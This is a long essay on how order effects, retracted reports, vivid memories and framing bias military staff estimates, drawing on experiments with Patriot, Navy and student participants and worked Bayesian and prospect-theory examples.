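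Hogarth and Einhorn expected later information to weigh more heavily when material is complicated, even in a single final judgment, because people cannot hold it all in mind and so work through it piece by piece. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), a study of family doctors, is consistent with this. The doctors read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new but passing neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. They estimated the chances of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They gave the ischaemic attack a lower probability when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning. The effect appeared in both more and less experienced doctors, and also when they gave only one estimate, at the end.

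### What Patriot officers did

Patriot is a US Army ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its officers watch radar tracks, judge whether each is friendly or hostile, and decide whether to fire. The cues arrive one at a time and sometimes conflict, so the job is a good way to test the model on professionals.

Leonard Adelman, a decision researcher at George Mason University, ran a series of experiments on this job with Terry Bresnick, Martin Tolcott and others between 1992 and 1997. In the simplest, published in 1993, trained air defence personnel read successive items about an aircraft on paper and gave a probability after each. They showed recency, giving more weight to later items, as the model predicts.

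Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, tested this in a more realistic setting, with officers using the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Their short account of the work, *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), reported that under certain conditions officers identified an aircraft differently, and took different engagement actions, when the same information came in a different order. This is a more serious finding than a shift of a few points on a probability scale, because the engagement actions include firing a missile.

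In the simulator, however, early cues tended to prevail. The step-by-step form of the model cannot produce this primacy effect with any constants, because the product of two strengths is never negative, so something must have happened to the later cue itself.

Adelman thought the officers reinterpreted information depending on when they received it. In his talk *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, he said that features of a situation can lead experienced people to do this. The result is primacy if they can explain the latest cue away and recency if they cannot. He found these order effects in officers working alone and in two-person teams, so a second person watching the same display was not enough to prevent them.

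For example, an officer who sees an aircraft flying along a corridor that friendly pilots use to return home may think it friendly. If it then leaves the corridor, the officer may suppose that the pilot is lost or the aircraft is damaged. An officer who first sees the aircraft outside the corridor may suspect an attacker and, when it enters, suppose that the enemy has found out where the corridor is. Each officer explains the second cue in a way that fits the belief formed from the first. This is probably easier in a simulator than on paper, because the officer can see the track's speed, height and surroundings and has more to build an explanation from.

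In the model, explaining a cue away means lowering its strength. If the officer who starts at 0.5 and receives two conflicting cues dismisses the second one entirely, the belief stays at 0.75 in one order and at 0.25 in the other, which is extreme primacy. Partial discounting can also produce primacy. With a first cue of strength 0.5, the order effect disappears when the second cue's strength falls to 1/3, and below that the first cue has more influence on the final belief.

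At exactly 1/3, both sequences end at 0.5, the answer that Bayes' rule gives for two equally strong cues. This much stubbornness cancels the overreaction that the model predicts, and slightly more produces the opposite error. Participants in an experiment may therefore show no order effect even if they weigh evidence incorrectly at each step.

The Patriot experiments are limited to identifications made within minutes by people watching one kind of display, whereas a brigade staff builds its assessment over hours or days and can argue about it. But the staff also has far more material for building explanations than an air defence officer does. If primacy comes from having a ready explanation, the effect could well be stronger in a headquarters than in a Patriot battery.

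### Are experts only recognising a pattern?

One of the two imaginary aircraft above left the friendly corridor and the other entered it, so an experienced officer might have good reason to judge them differently. Some researchers have therefore argued that order effects among trained people are not a bias. In their view, experts match the whole sequence of cues to patterns they know, so a different order forms a different pattern. This view applies Klein's recognition model to a series of cues.

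Bruce Perrin, Barbara Barnett and colleagues examined this claim in *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (2001). Experienced, active-duty US Navy officers worked with a simulation of up-to-date ship defence systems. The order of the information significantly affected their judgments, in a way consistent with a judgment bias. Order effects therefore appeared in a second service and on different equipment, among experts doing a task that resembled their own work.

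They noted that pattern matching could still explain the results if it works as it does in memory, where people reconstruct what they saw and add details they only inferred. For example, an officer who has just recognised a track as an attacker might remember its earlier turn as sharper than it was.

An officer whose memory of the turn has changed to suit the latest cue is matching patterns, but the judgment is still wrong. Pattern matching would excuse an order effect only if the officer could learn something about the aircraft from the sequence of cues. In any one experiment, that depends on whether a real pilot's intentions would have made one sequence more likely than the other. They would not if the order reflects only which sensor reported first.

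### Does practice help?

A radar task can easily provide the regular cues and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) provided both to 140 undergraduates, who played the commanding officer of a warship. The students learned, one after the other, whether each aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it identified itself as friendly when warned. They rated the chance that it was friendly, from 0 to 100, before receiving any information and after each piece. Between tests they went through four blocks of 36 practice aircraft and could find out what each one really was.

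Before practice, the students showed a recency effect, giving more weight to the later report. Their final rating averaged 41.9 when a friendly sign came first and a hostile one second, and 50.8 in the reverse order. This difference had disappeared after the third block of practice and was still absent after the fourth. Under the model, two reports of strength 0.3 would produce a gap of about nine points, so the effect was modest even at the start.

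With practice, the students' ratings before any evidence moved toward the true base rates but did not reach them. In one group, three in four practice aircraft were friendly, so the right rating before any evidence was 75. The students' average rose from 56.7 after the first block to 68.6 after the last. In another group, only one in four was friendly, and the average fell from 47.8 to 40.2, still well above 25.

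Wang and colleagues thought that confidence was responsible, because people with little experience overreact to each new piece of evidence, while those whose beliefs rest on many cases revise them less and more realistically. If so, recency should be worst at the start of an unfamiliar campaign. But the students became confident by seeing the right answer, and officers can become sure of themselves without seeing one, as Kahneman did when assessing officer candidates. Confidence gained that way might reduce recency but make officers stubborn.

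Other experiments with similar tasks are less encouraging. *The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* found that recency remained in people's ratings of belief even when they used base rates correctly. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants also sorted planes into hostile and commercial by route and identification, with feedback after each. Their judgments generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. Plenty of feedback on a simple task therefore removes the effect only sometimes, and staff officers get much less feedback on a more complex task.

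The source of a report can also affect how much weight people give it, in ways that are hard to justify. In *Sequential Revision of Belief, Trust Type, and the Order Effect*, 70 college-aged participants estimated the probability of an attack from a series of reports. Some were told that the reports came from an expert intelligence officer, others that they came from a longtime friend. Confirming information raised the estimate more when it came from the officer, but contrary information lowered it more when it came from the friend. If participants trusted the officer's knowledge more, they should have given the officer's reports more weight in both cases. The participants were students and the attack warnings were fictional, but people in a headquarters also get information from trusted friends and official experts.

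### Reports that turn out to be false

The reports discussed so far were true or at least unchallenged. Staffs must also deal with retracted reports, such as the prisoner's lie that contributed to the brigade's 70% confidence in a southern attack.

Suppose the staff had treated the statement as twice as likely if the attack were coming in the south. By Bayes' rule, removing it halves the 7 to 3 odds to 7 to 6, or about a 54% chance of an attack in the south. That figure is correct if the prisoner simply knew nothing. If the enemy sent the prisoner across the river to say "south", the lie is itself a sign that the attack is coming in the north, and the figure should be lower.

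Psychologists learned how hard it is to withdraw information partly by deceiving their own research participants. In a 1970s experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received false feedback on how well they were doing. The experimenters had decided in advance who would seem to succeed and who would seem to fail. Even after they explained this, participants still believed they were better or worse than average at the task, and people who had only watched still believed it of them.

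Heuer discusses this result in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, another chapter of his book for CIA analysts. He favours the explanation, which he calls interesting but speculative, that people invent causes for evidence when they first receive it. One participant who seemed to do well credited her empathy and the insight she had gained from the writings of a novelist who had killed himself. Her theory of why she was good at the task still stood after she learned that her score was false.

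Heuer gives the example of a secret agent who has been reporting for some time and turns out to be under hostile control. An analyst who has formed impressions from the agent's reports can easily keep them by arguing that the information was true anyway, because enemies pass on true facts to make an agent credible, or by doubting the report that exposed the agent. Either argument may be correct, but the exposure looks doubtful because of the same impressions it calls into question.

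Intelligence officers more often learn that a report is doubtful than that it is false. According to Heuer, people tend to deal with this by either accepting the report fully or rejecting it fully. In his example, a report is 75% likely to be true and, if true, would make some event 75% likely. An analyst who accepts the report will put the event at 75%, but Heuer's answer is 56%, which is 75% of 75%. Strictly, 56% is a minimum, since the event might also happen if the report is false. If the event has a 40% chance in that case, the total is 66%. Either way, the analyst who treated "probably true" as "true" is too sure, and the commander cannot tell this from the final estimate.

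### The warehouse fire

In 1988, A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow in Britain devised the experiment that established the continued influence of withdrawn information. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert at the University of Michigan developed it further and, in 1994, named the continued influence effect. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, much as a duty officer would. They first read that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, then read a correction stating that the closet was empty. Afterward they answer questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions.

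Most participants could report the correction when asked, but many still used the paint and the gas to explain what had happened. People who had never read about them seldom thought of such things. Johnson and Seifert also varied the timing and found that an immediate correction worked no better than one that came several messages later, although they had expected people corrected at once to have fewer conclusions to undo.

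People may keep using the discredited detail because mentioning paint and gas brings them to mind, an explanation that resembles the availability heuristic. Johnson and Seifert tested this against the alternative that the detail persists because it has a causal role in the story. They found that the causal role mattered, since merely mentioning paint and gas did not have the same effect when they could not explain the fire. This suggests that a staff will find it hardest to discard the reports that explained the most. A prisoner's account of why the enemy chose the south should be harder to discard than a prisoner's report of seeing trucks there.

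The causal account also suggests that a correction should offer another explanation. Retracting only the report of paint and gas leaves the explosions unexplained, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. When Johnson and Seifert supplied another cause, by reporting signs of arson, participants relied on the paint and gas much less. For the staff, "the prisoner was lying" is a weak correction. "The prisoner was lying, and the vehicles he described belong to a depot that has been there since spring" should work better, provided it is true, because a staff eager for an explanation could easily settle on a guess.

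### Why a correction falls short

The second main explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. The false report and its retraction are separate memories, and a question about the fire may bring back only the report. In a study of accusations against political candidates, participants recalled the accusations better than the refutations after a delay. Over several days and shift changes, a headquarters staff could forget the retraction while the original report remains part of their picture of the enemy.

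However, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) point out in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* that the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well, so forgetting cannot fully explain it. They gave some participants a detailed warning about the effect in advance, which reduced reliance on the withdrawn information but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them did less. Adding an alternative explanation to the detailed warning reduced the effect further, but not completely. The benefit of warnings suggests that people can suppress a withdrawn report when they make the effort to remember that it was withdrawn, so both explanations of the effect are probably partly right.

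An experiment by economists suggests a more basic difficulty, that people find it harder to use information about old information than information about the world. Participants saw coloured balls drawn from a box, estimated what was in the box, and sometimes learned that an earlier draw had carried no information. They had no fire to explain and little to remember, yet the withdrawn draws went on affecting their estimates. They also learned less from a retraction than from a new draw that should have changed their estimates by the same amount. In the brigade, learning that the prisoner lied should change the staff's estimate as much as a new sighting in the north with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for the south. If the economists' result carries over, the new sighting will change it more.

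Wang and colleagues describe two theories of justified belief that help to explain why. In the first, a person holds each belief for reasons and gives it up when those reasons fail. In the second, a person keeps any belief that fits with the rest. The first takes a lot of work because it requires keeping track of why one believes everything, and people mostly behave as the second describes. By the time the interrogators discredit the prisoner, so much of the brigade's plan fits a southern attack that the estimate seems well supported without his statement. A staff can in principle do better than an individual because it keeps written records, but it can trace which estimates rested on the prisoner only if someone noted this when the estimates were made.

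Some of the effect may also be reasonable. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues argued in 2020 that a reader who doubts the correction ought to keep some belief in the original claim. In the warehouse story, one person said there was paint in the closet and another said there was not, and the reader need not fully trust the second. Interrogators make mistakes too. This defence does not apply to the coloured-ball task, where participants had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about an earlier draw.

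Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that misinformation on average kept a small influence after it was corrected. Experimenters told participants that a fictitious man had kicked his dog, then withdrew the claim. The claim still influenced participants in one experiment, but participants in two others discounted it completely. A staff should therefore not assume that every withdrawn report is still distorting its estimate. Withdrawn reports are most likely to keep distorting it if they explained something that nothing else explains.

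The best-known test involving war is a 2005 study in which Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Australia about news reports from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some reports were true, some had been retracted and some were invented by the experimenters. German and Australian participants who knew that a report had been retracted believed it less. American participants generally did not, even when they were sure of the retraction. Distrust of the official reasons for the war helped explain the difference, as people who distrusted those reasons discounted the retracted reports more. The participants were civilians judging news rather than officers judging intelligence, and the countries differed in many other ways. But the result suggests that people give up a story more easily if they already doubt it, and few people on a staff have reason to doubt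 the story on which their own plan is based.

### Magruder's principle

Deception planners had a rule about the persistence of beliefs before psychologists had much data on it. The rule, known as Magruder's principle, is that it is generally easier to make an opponent keep an existing belief than to change it with false evidence. The US Army's 1988 manual on battlefield deception gives it as a maxim. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In April 1862 he held a line near Yorktown, Virginia, with a small force and marched his men about in view of the Union army to make them look like many more. The Union commander, George McClellan, who was already inclined to think himself outnumbered, halted and prepared a siege.

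The psychological case for the principle is fairly good. A target that already expects something will give more weight to reports that support it, as Tolcott's analysts did, and may explain away contrary ones, as the Patriot officers did. The continued influence effect also helps the deceiver, since a planted report may still influence the target after the target has exposed it. The deceiver has an advantage even against an unbiased target, because under Bayes' rule a target that is 70% confident needs less evidence to reach 90% than one that is 30% confident.

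The standard illustration is Operation Fortitude South, part of the deception that covered the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944. According to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, the planners wanted to reinforce the German high command's belief that the main landings would come in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. They invented an army group in south-east England, gave it a famous commander, George Patton, and supported the story with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents.

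WW2 Days' *OPERATION FORTITUDE DECEPTION READY FOR LIVE TESTING*, a popular history page and not a strong source, says Hitler and his headquarters had settled by May 1944 on Normandy, followed by Brittany, as the likeliest targets. The Germans may therefore not have believed in Calais throughout, with the Allies merely encouraging them. On this account, the planners' main task was to persuade the Germans, once the landings had begun, that Normandy was a diversion. They would then have exploited a broader belief that a second, larger attack was still to come.

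An invasion is about the strongest contrary evidence a staff can receive, but the phantom army gave the Germans a way to explain the Normandy landing as a diversion. Suppose that on 5 June a German staff officer put the chance that the main attack would come at Calais at 70%. If the Allies had enough divisions for two invasions, they might land in Normandy first to draw off the reserves. Say the chance of a Normandy landing was 50% if Calais was the main target and 100% if Normandy was. The landing would then cut the officer's odds on Calais from 7 to 3 down to 3.5 to 3, which still leaves Calais slightly ahead at 54%. If the officer had known that the army group in Kent did not exist, a diversion on that scale would have seemed nearly impossible, with a chance of perhaps 5%. The odds would then be 0.35 to 3, and the estimate for Calais about 10%.

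Given these invented but not absurd figures, an unbiased officer on the evening of 6 June could still have expected the main attack to come at Calais. The deception gave the officer false evidence about Allied strength, and sound reasoning from that evidence led to the wrong conclusion. The Germans also had ordinary military reasons to keep troops near Calais, including the short crossing and the direct route to Germany. Belief persistence is easier to suspect in the following weeks, because most of the German Fifteenth Army stayed in the Pas-de-Calais well into July, although each week without a second landing should have lowered the estimated probability of one.

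## Do vivid or recent events distort a staff's estimates?

True reports can mislead a staff if its officers remember some of them much better than others. Officers will remember an ambush that killed friends more easily than forty quiet patrols, so if they judge the danger by what comes to mind, they will probably overrate it. Psychologists have good laboratory evidence that people judge frequency this way. The evidence that it distorts military staffs' estimates is much thinner than the evidence that analysts underweight contrary reports.

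### Why ease of recall affects estimates

The idea comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who reported ten studies with about 1,500 participants in *Availability*. They pointed out that common things are generally easier to recall or imagine than rare ones, so ease of recall is a useful clue to frequency. People are also good at judging how easily things will come to mind. In one study, participants had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across sixteen such problems, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 (the maximum is 1) with the average number of words people produced.

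Errors arise because ease of recall also depends on things other than frequency. The letter R puzzle, which Klein criticised, comes from this paper. The 152 participants judged five consonants, all of which are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. However, 105 of them thought that most of the five were more common as the first letter, and the median estimate for each consonant was that it appeared first twice as often as third.

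Other participants estimated how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. There are as many committees of eight as of two, 45 of each, because choosing two members amounts to choosing the eight to leave out. Yet people gave lower estimates for larger committees. Small committees are easier to picture, while any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart. A staff considering ten crossing sites could likewise think of fewer ways for the enemy to attack at eight of them than at two, although there are equally many.

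These results do not show whether people who thought K was more common at the start of words relied on how easily such words came to mind or on how many they thought of. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated these explanations. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Those who recalled twelve had twice as much evidence, but they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Finding twelve examples is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few to find. When the experimenters gave them a reason to blame the difficulty on background music, they stopped relying on it.

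*The availability heuristic revisited* describes a later experiment, with only 28 undergraduates, that extended this to estimates of frequency. Participants gave the lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant in the setting had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them.

If officers behave in the same way, the number of examples a commander asks for could change their estimate. An officer asked for two recent signs of trouble in the north will name them quickly and may feel that the north is dangerous. Asked for ten, the same officer may run out at six and feel reassured, although six signs are more worrying than two. Nobody seems to have tested this with officers.

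### When is a vivid event good evidence?

An officer who raises an estimate after an attack may be learning from it. In Williams's example of two lieutenants, one has seen roadside bombs and the other has read about them. Suppose the brigade's log records 1,000 patrols, 40 of which met a bomb (4%), and the first lieutenant led 20 of those patrols and met three bombs (15%). If all the roads are equally dangerous, the right estimate for the next patrol is 4%. The log already includes the lieutenant's patrols, so raising the estimate to 10% because of them would count the same three bombs twice. But if the lieutenant always used one road, and the log records seven bombs in 50 patrols there, the right estimate for that road is 14%, and the brigade's average would be too low.

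Williams also suggests that naval officers probably thought a collision more likely after the submarine USS Hartford struck the USS New Orleans, although the true risk was the same as before. But officers could reasonably raise their estimate, because a collision is evidence about how large the risk was all along. Suppose they thought it equally likely that crews were careful, with a 1% chance of a collision each year, or careless, with a 5% chance. Their estimate would be 3%. A collision is five times as likely with careless crews, so under Bayes' rule it should raise the estimate to about 4.3%. An officer who raised it to 10% would be overreacting, since even careless crews have only a 5% chance.

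Recent events can deserve more weight than old ones. If the enemy has just changed its methods, last week's attacks predict next week's better than last year's do. To show bias, a critic therefore has to show that the estimate rose more than the event justified.

Selective reporting can make the problem worse. *Availability*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. People probably misjudged this in part because they hear more about murders. A headquarters may have a similar problem, because a patrol that finds a bomb files a long report with photographs, while a patrol that finds nothing adds one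 line to a log.

First-hand reports are harder to judge. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer accepts that personal observation should usually prevail when it contradicts an abstract theory or a second-hand account. He also warns that most visitors to a foreign country meet a small, unrepresentative part of its population, and that an analyst will remember such a visit for a long time. A commander who has driven through one quiet town may have learned very little about the province.

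Heuer's best evidence that vivid experience outweighs statistics is about doctors who smoke. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, all doctors knew the statistics, but the further their specialty was from the lungs, the more likely they were to smoke. Radiologists who examined lung X-rays every day smoked least. Doctors who chose to work on lungs may have differed from the others to begin with, so experience may not explain the whole pattern. If it does, it made these doctors behave more sensibly. An officer who has seen what a roadside bomb does may likewise take a justified precaution that others know about but skip.

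The entry *Availability heuristic*, on a behavioural economics website, cites a 1991 study by Poses and Anthony in which doctors who had recently seen a condition became more likely to diagnose it again. These doctors are a closer parallel to an intelligence officer who has just seen a feint. But their response would be sensible if the illness was spreading, just as the officer would be sensible to suspect another feint from an enemy who had begun to use them.

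### Dangers missing from the list

Officers may also underrate a threat because nobody has mentioned it. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics divided 100 imagined cars that would not start among the branches. A second group saw the diagram with three branches missing. They should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they assigned only about half. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

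Staffs make similar lists when they write down the enemy's possible courses of action. Suppose a hurried staff leaves out courses that a full list would have given a 30% chance. If its officers behaved like the mechanics, they would add only 15 percentage points to "something else" and spread the other 15 over the courses they had listed. They would become more confident in the southern attack although no new report had arrived. Expertise reduced the mechanics' error but did not remove it, and their problem was simpler and better organised than an intelligence section's.

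### Students detecting incidents at speed

Staffs also have to judge many incoming reports quickly. In *Training for Rapid Interpretation of Voluminous Multimodal Data*, Blunt, Stanley and Folds (2008) tested whether people make seven known kinds of error in rapid decisions, and whether they make fewer after training to recognize situations where those errors are likely. In four experiments, student volunteers tried to detect incidents in a simulation using information in several formats.

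All seven kinds of error occurred. Participants who knew in general terms that the material contained traps raised fewer false alarms. But individuals given specialised training against the errors did no better than a control group.

A fall in false alarms can be misleading. Teams raised far fewer than individuals did, but they also detected fewer real incidents, and the trained teams reported the fewest of both. Working together may therefore have made people more reluctant to report anything, without making them better at telling real incidents from false ones.

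These experiments also differ from Tversky and Kahneman's because the participants looked for incidents in the information they received, whereas the availability heuristic concerns what people can recall when they estimate how common something is. The experiments support a general worry about hurried judgment, but they are only indirect evidence that memorable events distort a staff's estimate of the enemy.

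### Officers who had studied the battle

A test closer to a staff's own work took place at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains planners for higher headquarters. Marcel Buis, a Dutch air defence officer studying there, wanted to know whether experience of one battle would mislead officers about the next. For his 2008 paper, *From the Knowledge of Understanding to Military Deception*, he gave one group of officers a three-hour lesson that included the first 36 hours of Syria's attack on the Golan Heights in October 1973. In the real battle, the Syrians committed their reserve division in the north and lost. The officers did not know the lesson was part of an experiment.

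Two days later, these officers and a control group played the defending commander in a simulation of the same battle, with the two sides called only "red" and "blue". Buis had changed the simulation so that the attackers' reserve went in further south and the attackers won. The officers wrote down what they expected before it started, and could change their answers as they watched. Buis predicted that those who had studied the battle would expect the reserve in the north and the attack to fail. Not everyone answered both questions.

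| Expectation before the simulation | Had studied the battle | Had not studied it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve will attack in the north | 10 of 22 (45%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 0.43 |
| Attackers will capture the bridges | 16 of 24 (67%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 0.15 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if studying the battle had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and neither result is close. The first difference was in the direction Buis predicted, but the second was in the opposite direction. He suggested that the lesson had focused on the Syrians' mistakes, so the officers had learned how the attack could succeed. If he is right, which is plausible, a single experience can push an estimate either way, depending on what people learn from it.

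At the rates Buis observed, the difference over the reserve would have needed roughly 150 officers in each group to reach significance, far more than the sample of a hundred that he thought would probably have confirmed his hypothesis. A hundred officers in all would have been just enough for the question about the bridges, but there the result went against his hypothesis.

His main hypothesis was that officers who had studied the battle would be slower to notice when the simulated one took a different course. He did not report a test of this, but his appendix lists when each officer changed an answer. All ten officers who had studied the battle and expected the reserve in the north gave up that answer, at a median of about 11 hours into the simulated fighting. The eight control officers with a recorded time for giving it up did so at a median of about 18 hours. The groups are too small to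 settle the question, but the difference runs against his hypothesis.

The control group may also have had the real battle in mind. The briefing sheet mentioned Mount Hermon, the town of Kuneitra and a holy day in early October, so an officer who knew some military history could have recognised the war. Even a clear result would not have proved a bias, because an officer who expects an attack to follow the course of an earlier one on the same ground may be reasoning well.

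### Claims that rest on anecdote

For confirmation bias, there is at least Tolcott's experiment with Army analysts. No one seems to have done an equivalent study of availability by asking soldiers or analysts, after a vivid event, how often something happens and comparing their answers with the records. Part of the reason may be institutional. In a 2009 report on neuroscience, the National Academies observed that the Army had no research unit devoted to assessing or improving decision making.

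Evidence is also scarce on base-rate neglect, the habit of judging a case by its striking features while ignoring how common such cases are. Suppose that 2% of the cars at a checkpoint carry a bomb, and that 80% of those cars sit low on their springs, as do 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 cars, 16 will be low and carry a bomb and 98 will be low and harmless, so a low car has about a 14% chance of carrying a bomb. A soldier who remembers last week's explosion might estimate a far higher chance, though searching the car might be right even at 14%. Of the experiments described so far, Wang's comes closest to testing this, because the students learned base rates only partly, but none of their aircraft was more memorable than the rest.

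Most claims about availability in the military rest on anecdotes rather than measurements. Williams argues that after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, protecting the force dominated the later deployments to Haiti and Bosnia because people could easily imagine the same thing happening there. That may be true, but political leaders had also just watched casualties end a mission, which gave them good reason for caution even if they judged the danger correctly. Nobody recorded how likely the planners thought another such battle was, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

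Williams also argues that units in Iraq and Afghanistan kept searching for important enemy figures on routes where bombs had exploded because the map of past strikes limited where they thought to look. These searches rarely succeeded, and he suggests that the enemy may have been hiding where there were no attacks. A unit could check this by comparing how often searches succeeded on and off those routes, but he gives no such data.

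He takes a better argument from Heuer, about the belief that deception is most likely when the stakes are high. People easily recall Pearl Harbor, the Normandy landings and the German invasion of the Soviet Union as support for it. But nobody has counted how often armies practise deception when little is at stake, so these cases cannot show that high stakes make it more likely. The same objection applies to much writing about availability in war, which collects cases where a vivid memory misled someone, though nobody has counted those where it gave a good warning.

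## Are commanders too cautious, and does caution colour their reading of a situation?

The caution that Williams described in Haiti and Bosnia could have come from commanders overestimating the danger or being less willing to accept it. Better evidence can correct a wrong estimate, but it cannot settle how many casualties a mission is worth.

### Caution in the plan and caution in the estimate

Suppose the brigade's staff put the chance of an attack in the north at 30% and in the south at 70%. If the commander moves the reserve north and the attack comes in the south, the brigade will lose 10 extra vehicles. If the reserve stays and the attack comes in the north, it will lose 40 extra. The expected extra loss is 7 vehicles if the reserve moves (70% of 10) and 12 if it stays (30% of 40), so the commander should move it even though the staff think an attack in the south is more likely. With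 these losses, moving is right whenever the chance of a northern attack is above 20%.

Planning against an unlikely danger is therefore not enough to show risk aversion. Sending the reserve north would be risk-averse if the chance were only 10%, because it would mean losing an average of 9 vehicles instead of 4 to rule out losing 40. A commander who believed the chance was 30% when the evidence supported 10% would be misjudging the risk.

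Misjudgment can make people reckless as easily as it can make them cautious. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found them overconfident. An officer who is 95% sure of an attack from the south, when the evidence supports only 70%, will leave the reserve where it is and look bold.

A cautious reading of the evidence is harder to spot. Suppose a patrol hears engines in the north at night, and the duty officer logs them as tanks because missing a tank attack would be far worse than a false alarm. The evidence supports a 15% chance of a northern attack, but the officer reports 30% to be safe. The commander moves the reserve if the chance is above 20%, a threshold that already allows for the damage a northern attack would do. The headquarters has therefore counted the same danger twice, and it moves the reserve when it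 should have left it in place, losing an average of 8.5 vehicles instead of 6.

Researchers could test whether caution colours officers' judgement by giving them identical reports, varying only how bad a surprise would be, and asking how likely one was. If it does, the estimates should rise with the stakes. None of the experiments with officers described here did this. The nearest evidence is a 2005 study that followed 129 Norwegian military sailors through an international operation. Sailors who thought the risk was greater worried more, but neither worry nor distress affected how great they thought the risk was. This is mildly reassuring, though the sailors were not interpreting ambiguous reports about an enemy.

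Waiting for more information can also look timid when it is the best choice. Suppose scouts could find out by morning whether the attack is coming in the north, in time for the reserve to move. A commander who waits loses 40 vehicles only if the attack comes in the north and arrives before the scouts report. If a northern attack has a 50% chance of arriving that early, the commander loses 6 vehicles on average by waiting, slightly fewer than the 7 lost by moving at once. If the chance is 70%, the average loss from waiting rises to 8.4, and the commander should move at once.

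The way a staff expresses uncertainty may affect this choice. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the poorer estimators. Briefing in percentages might therefore make a commander more cautious but the staff more overconfident in its own estimates. In a separate experiment, 106 university students faced a fictitious, urgent military decision with the probabilities given as ranges, and almost half postponed it. Neither result shows how much delay would have been right.

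### Why the wording of a briefing can change the choice

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts when people will avoid a gamble and when they will seek one. It assumes that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not by the total they end up with. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put typical numbers on the theory, using the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles for money:

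- value of a gain of x = x^0.88
- value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose 600 soldiers are cut off. One plan will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A staff officer can also describe the two plans by how many soldiers they would lose. The table gives the value of each plan multiplied by its probability.

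| Wording | Certain plan | Gamble | The theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers saved | 200 saved: 106 | one-in-three chance of 600 saved: 93 | the certain plan |
| Soldiers lost | 400 lost: −439 | two-in-three chance of 600 lost: −418 | the gamble |

The exponent of 0.88 causes the reversal, because it makes each further life count for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 soldiers is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 is only about 1.4 times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 seems less bad than losing 400 for certain. The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which understate large probabilities. With the 1992 weights, a two-in-three chance of losing everyone counts as about 56%, and the gamble's score in the second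 wording improves to about −353.

The multiplier of 2.25 does not affect the choice in the 600-soldier problem, because it applies to both plans in the second row. It matters when one plan can bring either a gain or a loss. If a raid has an even chance of capturing vehicles or losing 10, the theory predicts that a commander will refuse it unless it could capture at least about 25.

*The Influence of Trait Emotion and Spatial Distance on Risky Choice* describes the original problem, which concerned a disease threatening 600 people. Most people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Either choice is defensible because both plans save 200 people on average, but switching is harder to justify when the facts stay the same. The switch may still be sensible if readers take "200 will be saved"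 to mean at least 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400, because they are then comparing different plans in the two wordings.

The reference point can matter as much as the wording. The commander in the earlier example could keep six of ten companies for certain or take an even chance of keeping all ten or only four. If the commander's reference point is the full brigade, the certain plan is a loss of four companies and scores −7.6, while the gamble scores −5.4, so the theory predicts the gamble. If the reference point is instead the six companies that higher headquarters planned on surviving, the certain plan scores zero. The gamble becomes an even chance of gaining four companies or losing two and scores −0.4, so the theory predicts caution.

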